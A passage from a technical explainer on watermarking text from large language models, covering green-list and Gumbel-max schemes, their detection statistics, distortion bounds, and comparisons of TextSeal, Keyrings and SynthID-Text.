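For a red token, the formula is the same but without e^δ in the numerator. At δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. If both words are on the same list, they stay at 50% each. The probability of "Mathematica" changes little. If it starts at 99%, it falls to 93% even if "Mathematica" is red and every alternative is green.

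The share of green tokens therefore depends on how much choice the model has. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the model picks a green token 69% of the time when two tokens are equally likely, and 88% of the time when very many are. When only one token is possible, it is green half the time, as in unmarked text.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this the soft version. In the hard version, the model may write only green tokens. That makes detection very easy, since an unmarked text of 16 tokens with γ = 0.5 has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being entirely green. But the hard version damages the text whenever the right word is red. After "Barack", the next word is almost always "Obama", and it would be red under half of all keys. The soft version still allows such words, but this weakens the signal in predictable text.

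The simplest form of the scheme uses one previous token as the seeding window and has no secret key, so anyone can run the detector, including an attacker who wants to know which words to replace. In the private form, the company keeps a key and runs the detector itself. An attacker who can query that detector might still reconstruct the lists by trial and error. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that reconstructing all of them takes V^(1+h) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the window length. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens with a one-token window and 125 trillion with a two-token window. But with a longer window, replacing one word changes the green lists for more of the words after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three tokens for the basic scheme. Some later schemes drop the window and use one fixed green list.

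### Counting the green tokens

Besides the text and the key, the detector needs γ and the model's tokenizer, but not the prompt. At each token, it hashes the key with the preceding tokens, rebuilds the green list and checks whether the token is on it. Let T now stand for the number of tokens checked, instead of the temperature. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test score z measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

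z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, about 50 tokens should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector finds 90 green tokens, then z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5. The usual way to turn z into a p-value treats the count as following a bell curve, which gives 3.2 × 10^−11, or about 1 in 31 billion. The exact p-value, from the binomial tail, is 6.5 × 10^−10, or about 1 in 1.5 billion.

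The two p-values differ by a factor of 20 because the bell curve is an approximation. When γ is below one half, the approximation makes very high counts look rarer than they are. The difference is larger in short texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues open their paper with a 36-token text that has 28 green tokens, where chance would give 9, and put the probability of such a count at 6 × 10^−14. The exact binomial probability is about 5 × 10^−11, nearly 800 times higher. Either probability is low enough to be convincing evidence of a watermark, but a tester who promises a particular false positive rate should use the binomial.

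Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 by the bell curve approximation. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, a text is flagged if it has at least 75 green tokens, but the exact rate is about 6 in 100,000. Both calculations assume the tokens are independent, which isn't true when phrases repeat.

### Why the test needs no reference answer

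The formula does not depend on what the text says. Suppose a watermarked model explains twice why leaves change colour in autumn, once through pigments and once through shorter days, and the two answers share no sentences. The green-list detector rebuilds the lists from each answer's own words, and it can find more green tokens than expected by chance in both.

The number of acceptable answers doesn't matter either, because each token is either green or red however many other words would have made sense in its place. The chance rate is γ instead of the classifier test's 1/m, and the tester knows γ because the developer chose it.

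A tester can also score part of a text. If a student pastes two watermarked paragraphs into an essay, the detector can check those paragraphs alone, leaving out only the first few tokens, because the preceding tokens that seed their green lists may be missing. The formula for z does not include δ, so a company can use a small δ for computer code and a larger one for essays without changing the detector.

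### How gamma, delta and length change the result

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, an open model from 2022 that is very small by current standards, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. For each setting, they used the model to generate about 500 continuations of news articles, each about 200 tokens long. They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a second, larger model would have to choose among at each step. Higher perplexity means the text is less natural by that second model's estimate.

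| δ | γ | Detection rate, z > 4 | Detection rate, z > 5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mark) | – | – | – | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 50.4% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% | 10.7 |

Raising δ from 1 to 2 greatly improved detection and increased perplexity by about one point. Raising it further to 5 improved detection only a little and increased perplexity by about 50%.

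The detector flagged none of the roughly 500 human texts in these runs, but a sample that size can only rule out false positive rates above about 0.6%. The much lower rate of 3 in 100,000 comes from the calculation.

At δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the detector missed 1.6% of marked texts. The average marked text had 159.5 green tokens out of 200, far above the threshold of about 128. If every text had been like the average one, the detector would have missed about 5 in 10 million. All the misses came from the quarter of texts with the least entropy. In some of them, the model was reproducing a news article almost word for word.

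The average z grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling z takes four times as much text. When 45% of the tokens are green and γ = 0.25, the average z reaches 4 at 75 tokens, 6.5 at 200 and 13 at 800.

The best value of γ is less clear. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that γ = 0.1 gave the best trade-off between average z and perplexity. But the highest z a text of T tokens can reach is √(T(1 − γ)/γ), which for 200 tokens is 14 at γ = 0.5 and 42 at γ = 0.1. Comparing settings by average z therefore favours short green lists, even when they do not help the test detect more watermarked texts.

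Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, compared settings by detection rate at a fixed false positive rate instead. They also replaced perplexity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the marked distribution q has moved from the original p:

D = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

It is zero if the watermark changes nothing. For the tie between "grey" and "overcast", with only one of them green and δ = 2, it is 0.33. These are their results for Llama-3-8B continuing text from the web:

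| δ | γ | Detection rate at 1 false positive in 10,000 | Detection rate at 1 in a million | Average D per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 9% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 17% | 3% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 100% | 99% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 99% | 97% | 0.35 |

At δ = 5, the short green list distorted the model almost twice as much as a list with γ = 0.5 and did not raise the detection rate. A long green list, with γ = 0.7, cut the distortion by nearly half and lowered the detection rate by at most three percentage points.

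Cai and colleagues dropped perplexity because a model that always wrote the word its judge considers most likely would get a very good perplexity despite losing all its variety. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' results may show this problem. When they used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one, perplexity stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 at every δ up to 5. This could mean either that the watermark barely harmed the quality of the text or that perplexity no longer measured the harm.

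### Choosing delta for each text

A developer could vary δ between positions or between green words. But Cai and colleagues prove that, within a single text, a constant δ achieves any given rise in green probability with the least total distortion. This is because a small increase in green probability adds distortion at a rate equal to the current δ. If δ were 3 at one position and 1 at another, the developer could lower the first and raise the second, keeping the total green probability the same while distorting the text less.

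The best constant δ differs between texts, however. A small δ is enough for a question about a favourite colour, where the model is free to choose, but a question about the capital of the United Kingdom needs a larger one to produce the same rise in green tokens. Nobody knows the right value before the model has written the answer, so Cai and colleagues adjust δ after each token, raising it if the rise in green probability fell short of a set target and lowering it if the rise exceeded the target.

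With a target of 0.3, this method detected 99% of the web texts at 1 false positive in 10,000, with an average D of 0.34. This is almost the same as the last row of the table, but the method is more consistent across models and prompts. A fixed setting of γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 was close to the best possible trade-off on Llama-3-8B but clearly worse than the best on OPT-2.7B. To achieve this consistency, the program favours green words most strongly where the model has the fewest plausible choices. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a high target could skew a correct answer or add unnecessary words.

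### The lean toward green words

A company normally uses the same key for a long time, and the lists don't change unless the key does. If "grey" is green after "cold and", it is green there for every customer, and the model will write "grey" there 88% of the time instead of 50%. Another key might favour "overcast" instead, but customers never see text generated with another key.

A customer can measure this bias towards green words without knowing the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the tester repeatedly asks a model to choose a word from a set after different sentences. With a green-list watermark, the preference for a word changes with the last few tokens before the choice and stays the same when only the earlier text changes. The test works only if the seeding window fits inside the part the tester varies.

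Averaging over all keys does not remove the distortion either. Suppose the model gives one word 90% and another 10%, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The first word's probability is then 98.5% if only that word is green, 55% if only the other is, and still 90% if both have the same colour. The average over all keys is 83%, so the watermark makes the less likely word more common overall. Green lists are therefore not distortion-free, and statisticians call such a watermark biased.

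Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using several keys to hide the pattern, ideally with green lists that balance one another so that word frequencies look normal. But using several keys weakens the test. If the program picks one of five keys at random for each token, the detector has to count a token as green when it is on any of the five lists. With γ = 0.25, this includes 76% of tokens in unmarked text. Switching keys only every 100 to 200 tokens avoids most of the loss in detection power.

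Some distortion is unavoidable for any fixed key, whatever the scheme. Cai and colleagues prove that the false positive rate and the miss rate of any detector must satisfy

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(1 − e^(−D))

where D is now the divergence summed over the whole text. If D is 0, the two rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing. If D is 1, they add up to at least 20%. *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) tightens this into an exact result, giving the smallest distortion that can achieve any chosen pair of error rates. Schemes that are distortion-free on average satisfy the same bound, because their distortion under any one key is not zero.

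### Pivots, and how to add up the evidence

The green-list test works because the tester knows how often tokens are green in unmarked text, regardless of who wrote it. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (*Annals of Statistics*, 2025) builds a general theory on this property.

In classical statistics, the most powerful test would compare the joint probability of the text and the key's random numbers with and without a watermark. This requires the model's next-token distribution at every position, which depends on the prompt. The tester usually doesn't have the prompt, even with full access to the model. The framework therefore replaces each token with a pivot, a number computed from the token and the key's random numbers at that position. On unmarked text, a pivot must have the same known distribution whatever the text is. On marked text, that distribution should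 shift. The second condition is needed because a random number from the key would meet the first on its own, but it contains no information about the text.

For a green list, the pivot Y is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. On unmarked text, it is 1 with probability γ. The detector converts each pivot into a score h(Y), adds up the scores and flags the text if

Σ h(Y) ≥ T·E₀ + c·√(T·V₀)

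E₀ and V₀ are the mean and variance of one score on unmarked text, and c depends on the permitted false positive rate (c = 2.33 for a rate of 1%). With h(Y) = Y, the mean is γ and the variance is γ(1 − γ), so the rule becomes z ≥ c, which is the green-list test.

Scoring the same pivot differently would not improve on counting green tokens. A detector that added five points for each green token and subtracted one for each red token would still rank texts of equal length in the same order. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of testing whether pivots follow their expected distribution. It leaves out green lists because their pivot has only two possible values, which reduces the tests to counting green tokens.

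The choice of score matters when the pivot can take many values. Suppose the key gives every candidate token a random number between 0 and 1, and the program tends to choose tokens with high numbers. The pivot is the chosen token's number, r. On unmarked text, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and on marked text it is more often close to 1. A detector could count the tokens with r above 1/e (about 0.37), which treats them like a green list containing 63% of the vocabulary. This count loses evidence because it treats 0.4 and 0.99 the same, whereas a score such as −log(1 − r) gives much more weight to 0.99. In the framework's experiments, on simulated text and on text from OPT-1.3B, the simple count missed more marked texts than the other scores tested.

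To find the best score without knowing the next-token distributions, the framework assumes only that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ. It then looks for the distribution within this limit that makes the watermark hardest to detect. For Δ below one half, that distribution has just two possible tokens, with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ. The best score for r is the logarithm of how much more likely that value is on marked text in this worst case than on unmarked text:

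h(r) = log(r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^((1−Δ)/Δ))

"Best" here means that the chance of missing a marked text is guaranteed to fall at the fastest exponential rate as the text gets longer. For green lists with γ = 0.25 and 45% of marked tokens green, the same theory gives a miss rate that eventually falls tenfold with every 27 additional tokens. If the model might be completely certain of every token, Δ is 0 and the theory does not guarantee any decline.

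A rule designed for the worst case can do less well in ordinary ones. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) says it is unclear whether the framework's rule is nearly as efficient as possible for the distributions in a particular text. The framework also uses the same score at every position, and its creators list scores that vary from token to token as an open problem.

Editing can leave the watermark on only some of a text's tokens, which raises a further doubt about simple sums. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compare how heavily people can edit a text before different tests fail. For a modified green-list scheme that removes the bias, a sum of scores fails on some heavily edited texts where a better test would still find the watermark. For textGrain, a newer scheme designed for the EU rules, the sum works wherever any test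 can, at least in the simplest setting. Even there, when a fixed share of the tokens still carries the mark, the sum's miss rate falls more slowly with text length than the best achievable rate.

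## Watermarks that replace the sampler's random numbers

A green list makes some words more likely than they are under the model's own distribution. In autumn 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI, devised a watermark that leaves the next-token distribution unchanged. The program that runs a model already needs random numbers to draw each token, and Aaronson's watermark computes those numbers from a secret key. He made the idea public in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022).

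The engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype at OpenAI that gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens, but OpenAI's leaders decided against using it. Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that they worried mostly about losing customers to a competitor that did not mark its text. He never wrote a paper on the scheme, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral have all since built watermarks based on it or something similar.

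### Drawing a token with the key

For every candidate token v, the program puts the key, the seeding window and the token itself through a hash function, which returns a number r_v between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson gave the rule for choosing a token. The program picks the one with the largest value of

r_v^(1/p_v)

Here p_v is the model's probability for token v. The exponent is a handicap: the less likely the token, the closer its number must be to 1 for it to win. Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026), in *Watermarking in vLLM*, use an example in which the candidates are "mat", "chair" and "table". Suppose the key gives them these numbers:

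| Token | Probability p | Number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 57% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| chair | 25% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| table | 18% | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The model writes "table" because the word's high number outweighs its low probability. When Rialland and colleagues repeated the draw 20,000 times with new numbers, the three words appeared in nearly their original proportions.

The proof that the proportions are right takes only a few lines. Call the token's result W_v = r_v^(1/p_v). Since r_v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, W_v falls below a value x with probability x^(p_v), and its density at x is p_v x^(p_v − 1). Token v wins with the result x if all its rivals fall below x. The chance of that is the product of their terms x^(p_u), which equals x^(1 − p_v) because all the probabilities add up to 1. So

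P(v wins) = ∫ p_v x^(p_v − 1) · x^(1 − p_v) dx = ∫ p_v dx = p_v

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The powers of x cancel, and the answer is exactly the model's own probability.

The rule is a form of the Gumbel-max trick, an established method for drawing from a list of probabilities. The open-source program vLLM, which many companies use to run language models, already drew its tokens this way, so adding the watermark mainly meant changing the source of the random numbers.

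### Scoring a text

Like the green-list detector, this one works without the prompt. It uses the key to recompute r for every token in the text. The score adds up

S = −Σ ln(1 − r)

over the T tokens of the text. A token with r = 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with r = 0.99 contributes 4.6.

On unmarked text, where r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each contribution follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The total then follows a gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T, which gives an exact p-value:

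p-value = e^(−S) Σ S^k / k!

The sum runs from k = 0 to T − 1. As with green lists, the formula assumes that the numbers are independent, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

If "grey" and "overcast" again each have a probability of one half, the exponents are equal, so the word with the larger random number is chosen. The larger of two random numbers has an expected score of 1 + ½ = 1.5, compared with 1 for a token in unmarked text. After 100 such choices, marked text scores 150 on average. Unmarked text averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so the marked average is five standard deviations above chance. A green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 would put the same 100 choices only 3.8 standard deviations above chance, and it would also change the probabilities.

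The exact p-value for a score of 150 is about 1 in 170,000. Five standard deviations on a bell curve would mean about 1 in 3.5 million, but unmarked text gets high scores more often than a bell curve predicts because a few high values of r can raise its total a lot.

Less evenly balanced choices produce a weaker signal:

| Probabilities of the candidates | Expected score per token | Choices needed to average five standard deviations |
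|---|---|---|
| 25% each for four tokens | 2.08 | 22 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.50 | 100 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.26 | about 380 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.05 | about 10,700 |

Aaronson proved that the length of text the detector needs grows roughly as log(1/α)/H², where H is the average entropy per token and α is the permitted error rate. If the entropy halves, the detector needs about four times as much text. Lowering the permitted error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million only doubles the required length.

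### What "distortion-free" promises

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, give a formal definition. A sampling rule is distortion-free if, for every next-token distribution p and every token v,

P(the rule picks v) = p(v)

where the probability is over the random draw of the key's numbers. The Gumbel-max rule meets this condition, and green lists do not.

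The definition helps answer a common objection. After Anthropic announced its watermark, the blogger John Gruber argued that nobody could hide a detectable signal in the choice of words without affecting their meaning. Aaronson replied that there is no original text for the watermark to spoil, since an ordinary answer is already a random pick from a huge number of possible ones. The proof above supports his reply for a single token drawn under a randomly chosen key.

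But a fixed key favours the same word after the same few tokens, as it does with green lists. If "grey" has a higher number than "overcast" after "today was cold and", the distortion-free scheme picks "grey" there every time the model gives the two words equal probability, while a green list with δ = 2 leads to "grey" at most 88% of the time. The favoured word changes with the tokens in the seeding window, though, so neither word should gain much over a large amount of varied text.

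The same rigidity can cause repetition within one answer. In a list, a comma or a line break comes before every item, so if the seeding window is one token long, each item starts from the same random numbers. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, for various lists, and with a one-token window the lists degenerated into repetition. A four-token window was much better but still sometimes produced noticeably repetitive text.

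Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore do not accept that Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free. Sander and colleagues at Meta call it distortion-free for single tokens, and reserve a stronger term, single-sequence distortion-free, for schemes that preserve the probability of a whole answer. A program can do this by using the key only the first time a seeding window occurs in an answer and drawing ordinary random numbers when it occurs again. Dathathri and colleagues introduced this safeguard for Google's watermark.

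Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over keys. Bahri and Wieting (2024), in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, show that a similar proof for a fixed key requires the phrases that the program hashes to behave as if they were independent. They note that this assumption is reasonable in some cases and "blatantly violated" in others, such as text whose phrases are strongly correlated.

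### The same prompt, the same text

Suppose a customer asks for a poem, dislikes it and sends the same prompt again. Without a watermark, the model would write a different poem. With the plain Gumbel-max scheme, the customer normally gets the same poem again. The scheme computes the sampler's random numbers from the key and the seeding window, which are the same as before at every step, as are the probabilities.

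This loss of diversity is closely tied to what makes the watermark easy to detect. *Improving the Trade-Off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) introduces a measure of watermark strength and finds it highest when the key's numbers fully determine each token. A developer who wants varied answers has to put some real randomness back, which usually makes the watermark harder to detect.

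Aaronson suggested mixing watermarked and ordinary sampling. If the program uses the key for only half of the tokens, 100 evenly balanced choices produce an average score of 125, which is 2.5 standard deviations above chance instead of 5. Reaching 5 standard deviations again takes 400 choices. Researchers designed later schemes to improve this tradeoff.

### A long sequence of random numbers

Kuditipudi and colleagues replaced the hash of the text with a fixed sequence of n sets of random numbers, which the company and the detector share. Each set has one number for every token in the vocabulary. For each answer, the program starts at a random point in the sequence and works through the sets in order, choosing tokens by the same rule as before. A repeated phrase gets new numbers each time, so lists do not get stuck. A single answer of up to n tokens has exactly the same distribution as unmarked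 text. Sending the prompt again usually gives a new starting point and a different answer.

The detector isn't given the starting point, so it compares the text with every position in the sequence and keeps the best match. Since the best of many matches can be close by chance, it repeats the search with freshly drawn sequences and counts how often they match at least as well as the real one. This gives a valid p-value without any assumption about how people write. But with 5,000 fresh sequences, the p-value can't go below about 1 in 5,000, and reaching 1 in a million takes about a million searches.

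A longer sequence hardly weakens the signal. When n rose from 64 to 4,096, the detector needed only 4 to 8 more tokens of text. But search time grows in proportion to n, while the number of answers the company can write before reusing a starting point grows only with the square root of n. This is the birthday paradox, which also makes it more likely than not that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday. At n = 4,096, the company would expect its first repeat after about 80 answers.

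Partial overlaps occur sooner. n must grow faster than mQ² for Q answers of m tokens each to look like ordinary samples when someone examines them together. For a million answers of 500 tokens each, mQ² is 5 × 10^14, which is far too many positions to search. The scheme therefore suits a small service better than one with hundreds of millions of users.

This kind of watermark also can't create a signal where the model's output is highly predictable. On ordinary instructions to Alpaca-7B, with a median answer of around 100 tokens, about 25% of the answers had a p-value of 0.01 or lower. A green list with δ = 2 did noticeably better. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute this largely to the green list's distortion of the model, which pushed Alpaca towards less predictable text.

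### Two keys

TextSeal, which Meta published in May 2026, returns to the seeding window but uses two keys. Before each token, the program picks one key at random to supply the numbers. When two words are equally likely, the keys favour different words half the time, and the random choice of key then determines which word appears. The same prompt can therefore produce many different texts.

The detector has no record of the coin tosses, so it computes a score under each key and takes the average. For an evenly balanced choice, the key used for the token gives 1.5 on average and the other key gives 1, for an average of 1.25. Averaging also reduces the noise. Over 100 unmarked tokens, the standard deviation of the total falls from 10 to 7.1. A text with 100 such choices therefore scores 25/7.1, or about 3.5, standard deviations above chance instead of 5. Reaching 5 takes 200 choices, half as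 many as it would take if the watermark were switched off for every other token.

Sander and colleagues recover some of the loss by changing the detector. A small auxiliary model estimates the entropy at each token, and the detector gives the highest-entropy tokens up to ten times the weight of the lowest-entropy ones. It also searches for watermarked stretches within a longer document, so that it can still detect a few paragraphs pasted into human-written text.

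Neither version of the two-key idea has produced a visible loss of quality. Meta's evaluators saw no difference between marked and unmarked text in 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages. Rialland and colleagues tested a two-key watermark in vLLM on mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The scores of the open model Qwen3.5-27B rose on one test and fell on the other two, by at most two percentage points, and the error bars overlapped.

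### Mixing the keys

In October 2026, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, replaced the coin toss. They turn each key's number for a token into a value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the two values G₁ and G₂. The program combines them and adds fresh random noise η from the same bell curve:

G = (G₁ + G₂)/√2

r = Φ(ρG + √(1 − ρ²) η)

The function Φ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. This number is uniformly distributed for any ρ from 0 to 1, so the earlier proof still applies and each token keeps its probability. At ρ = 1 the keys alone determine the number, so repeated prompts return the same text, while ρ = 0 gives no watermark. A company can choose any value in between.

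A detector with both keys can compute G at every token, so it no longer has to average the right score with an irrelevant one. The noise step comes from AutoMark, an earlier one-key scheme, and in ordinary use TextSeal2 performs exactly like AutoMark. The second key lets the company publish one key, so that anyone can run a weaker test, while keeping the stronger test to itself.

TextSeal2 also addresses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them all at once, and the program replaces the first one that fails. In Meta's experiments, about a third of the text came from these replacements. Earlier schemes either left the replacement tokens unmarked or marked them with a different key, which splits the signal.

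To mark them with the same keys, TextSeal2 treats the Gumbel-max rule as a race. Each token covers a distance of −ln r_v at a speed of p_v, and the first to finish enters the text. The winner is the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v). When the race ends, the distances the other tokens have left follow the same distribution as fresh ones, so the program can run a second race over them to choose the replacement without favouring any token.

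### A hidden keyring for each request

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2, 2026, describes another way to vary the answers. The program has several sets of keys, called keyrings, and secretly picks one at random for each request. With 16 keyrings, two identical prompts have a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same one. For more variety, Mistral can also add fresh noise as in TextSeal2, with ρ = 0.95.

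With a set of keys, the detector has to test for each one, as Bahri and Wieting had already pointed out. The simplest way to allow for this is to divide the permitted false positive rate among the tests, as Szyller and colleagues did for DAWN's customers. With 16 keyrings and an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, each test could wrongly flag only 1 in 16,000 unmarked texts. On a bell curve, that raises the threshold from 3.1 to 3.8 standard deviations. The increase is the same at any text length, whereas TextSeal's coin toss always removes about 30% of the signal. In a long text, the keyrings should therefore weaken detection less than the coin toss does.

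Mistral's detector, TextOrca, sorts tokens by probability and weights their scores accordingly. It uses an exact formula for the weighted sum's distribution on unmarked text, so Mistral doesn't have to calibrate it on samples. Its p-values are conservative, meaning they err toward missing a watermark. A computer proof checker has verified the method's guarantees. TextOrca doesn't depend on Mistral's way of generating text. When Mistral ran it on text marked by TextSeal, it detected the watermark in more answers than TextSeal's own entropy-weighted detector did.

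On the same day, Mistral turned on watermarking for all users of its assistant, Vibe, and opened a public detection page. Customers who use its models through the API have to turn the watermark on themselves. In *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, the company warns that its detector may flag a whole document when a model wrote only part of it.

### Comparing detection rates

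A fair comparison must hold diversity constant, since a scheme could otherwise score best by returning the same answer every time. Mistral measured diversity by Self-BLEU, which rises when several answers to the same prompt share more wording. Mistral compared the schemes on 256-token answers, at settings where the watermark raised Self-BLEU by about 3.3 points and with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. Keyrings, with and without the added noise, detected 91% to 95% of marked answers, more than TextSeal2, Google's SynthID-Text or OpenAI's textGrain. Keyrings also had the highest detection rate on two Qwen models.

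Mistral ran this comparison itself, and chose the prompts, the diversity measure and the settings for its competitors' schemes. Meta's comparison in *TextSeal2* has the same weakness and a different winner. Sander and colleagues used 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, again with a false positive rate of 0.1% and equal diversity. They published two months before Mistral, so Keyrings is missing:

| Scheme | Detection rate, ordinary decoding | Detection rate, speculative decoding |
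|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain with its own method for speculative decoding | – | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

TextSeal2's 91% and Keyrings' 91% to 95% were measured on different prompts and lengths, so they don't show which scheme is better. In ordinary decoding, TextSeal2's two-point lead over SynthID-Text and textGrain is within the margins of error. SynthID-Text's eight-point lead over the first TextSeal is larger, and it reverses Meta's earlier result. In May, Meta reported that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text at every level of diversity, using a larger Qwen model, 400-token answers and a lower temperature.

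The differences are much bigger under speculative decoding, but they depend heavily on how the tester runs the competing schemes. With Meta's standard procedure, textGrain detected 67% of the answers, compared with 84% under the procedure textGrain's developers recommend, which produced about 5% fewer tokens per round of drafting.

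## Tournament sampling and entropy budgets: the schemes behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

Google marks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text, Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude, and OpenAI built textGrain for ChatGPT. Like the Gumbel-max rule, both schemes keep each word's probability unchanged on average over all keys. But under that rule the key determines every word, while these schemes leave part of the choice to ordinary random numbers, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

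### A knockout tournament for every token

To write one token with SynthID-Text, the program hashes the key together with the last four tokens. The result gives every token in the vocabulary a set of scores, one for each round of a tournament, and each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Dathathri and colleagues, who call the method Tournament sampling, refer to the rounds as layers. With three layers, the program goes through these steps:

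1. It draws eight candidates from the model's next-token distribution. The same token can come up several times.
2. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher layer 1 score wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. The four winners form new pairs and compete on their layer 2 scores, and the last two compete on layer 3.
4. The winner goes into the text.

Suppose the model would continue "The weather today was cold and" with "grey" half the time and with "overcast" or "windy" a quarter of the time each. The key gives the three words these scores:

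| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight draws produce "grey" four times and the other words twice each. In layer 1, "grey" loses to "overcast" in one match and to "windy" in another, but it advances from a third match, where both entries are "grey". "Overcast" meets "windy" in the remaining match, and the random draw picks "overcast". In layer 2, "windy" and "grey" each beat an "overcast". "Grey" then beats "windy" in layer 3, so the model writes "grey". The model's own probabilities still affect the result because likely words enter the tournament more often.

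The detector uses the key to recompute the scores of the word that appears in the text. For "grey" they are 0, 1 and 1. It does the same for all T tokens and all m layers and takes the average:

Score = (1/(mT)) Σ Σ g_ℓ(x_t)

Here g_ℓ(x_t) is the layer ℓ score of the token at position t. These scores average one half in unmarked text and more in marked text. As with green lists, the detector needs neither the prompt nor the model.

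Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers, which would require more than a billion candidates for every token. The program can avoid drawing them by calculating what each layer does to the probabilities. Let G be the total probability of all tokens that score 1 in a layer. A token that scores 0 can win only by meeting another token that scores 0 and surviving the tie, so its probability falls from p(v) to p(v)(1 − G). For a token that scores 1, the probability rises to p(v)(2 − G). One formula covers both cases:

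new p(v) = p(v)(1 + g(v) − G)

Over all keys, g(v) and G both average one half. They cancel, and the token keeps its original probability.

The cancellation works only when two candidates compete in each match. With three, a word that has a 90% probability and only one alternative would average 88.2% after one layer. Gemini uses matches of two, but Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for developers who want a stronger watermark and accept some loss of quality.

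### What each layer adds to the signal

A match can carry a signal only if its two candidates are different tokens. Two draws give the same token with probability Σ p(v)², and then the winner scores 1 half the time, as in unmarked text. If the tokens differ, the winner scores 0 only when both of them do, so it scores 1 three-quarters of the time. For the first layer, this gives

expected score = 1/2 + (1 − Σ p(v)²)/4

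When "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, the expected score is 0.625. If one of them has a probability of 90%, the expected score falls to 0.545. When "Mathematica" is certain, the expected score is exactly 0.5, so the word provides no evidence of a watermark.

Each layer also leaves less randomness in the word choice for later layers to use. For half of all keys, layer 1 turns the tie between "grey" and "overcast" into a 75–25 split. The expected score therefore falls to 0.609 in layer 2 and 0.597 in layer 3, and is below 0.53 by layer 30.

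Extra layers still help at first, because the detector gets more scores from every token. Over 100 evenly balanced choices, the average is 2.5 standard deviations above chance with one layer and 3.8 with three. Eventually a new layer adds mostly noise to a plain average, and Dathathri and colleagues found that some other ways of combining the scores detect the watermark better. They also tried a detector that gives no verdict on uncertain texts and could hold the detection rate at 95% and the false positive rate at 1% on the rest.

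In tests by its developers, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked answers than the Gumbel-max scheme did at the same text length, especially at low temperatures. The gap was smaller when the model had more freedom in choosing words. Both schemes reduced the variety between answers, but SynthID-Text reduced it less for a given detection rate.

The tournament adds little time to text generation. Gemma 7B, an open Google model, took 15.615 milliseconds per token with 30 layers and 15.527 without them, an increase of 0.57%. Google developed two methods for combining the watermark with speculative decoding, one that preserves the signal but may slow the model down and one that keeps the speed but may weaken the signal.

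### Testing the marked text on Gemini's users

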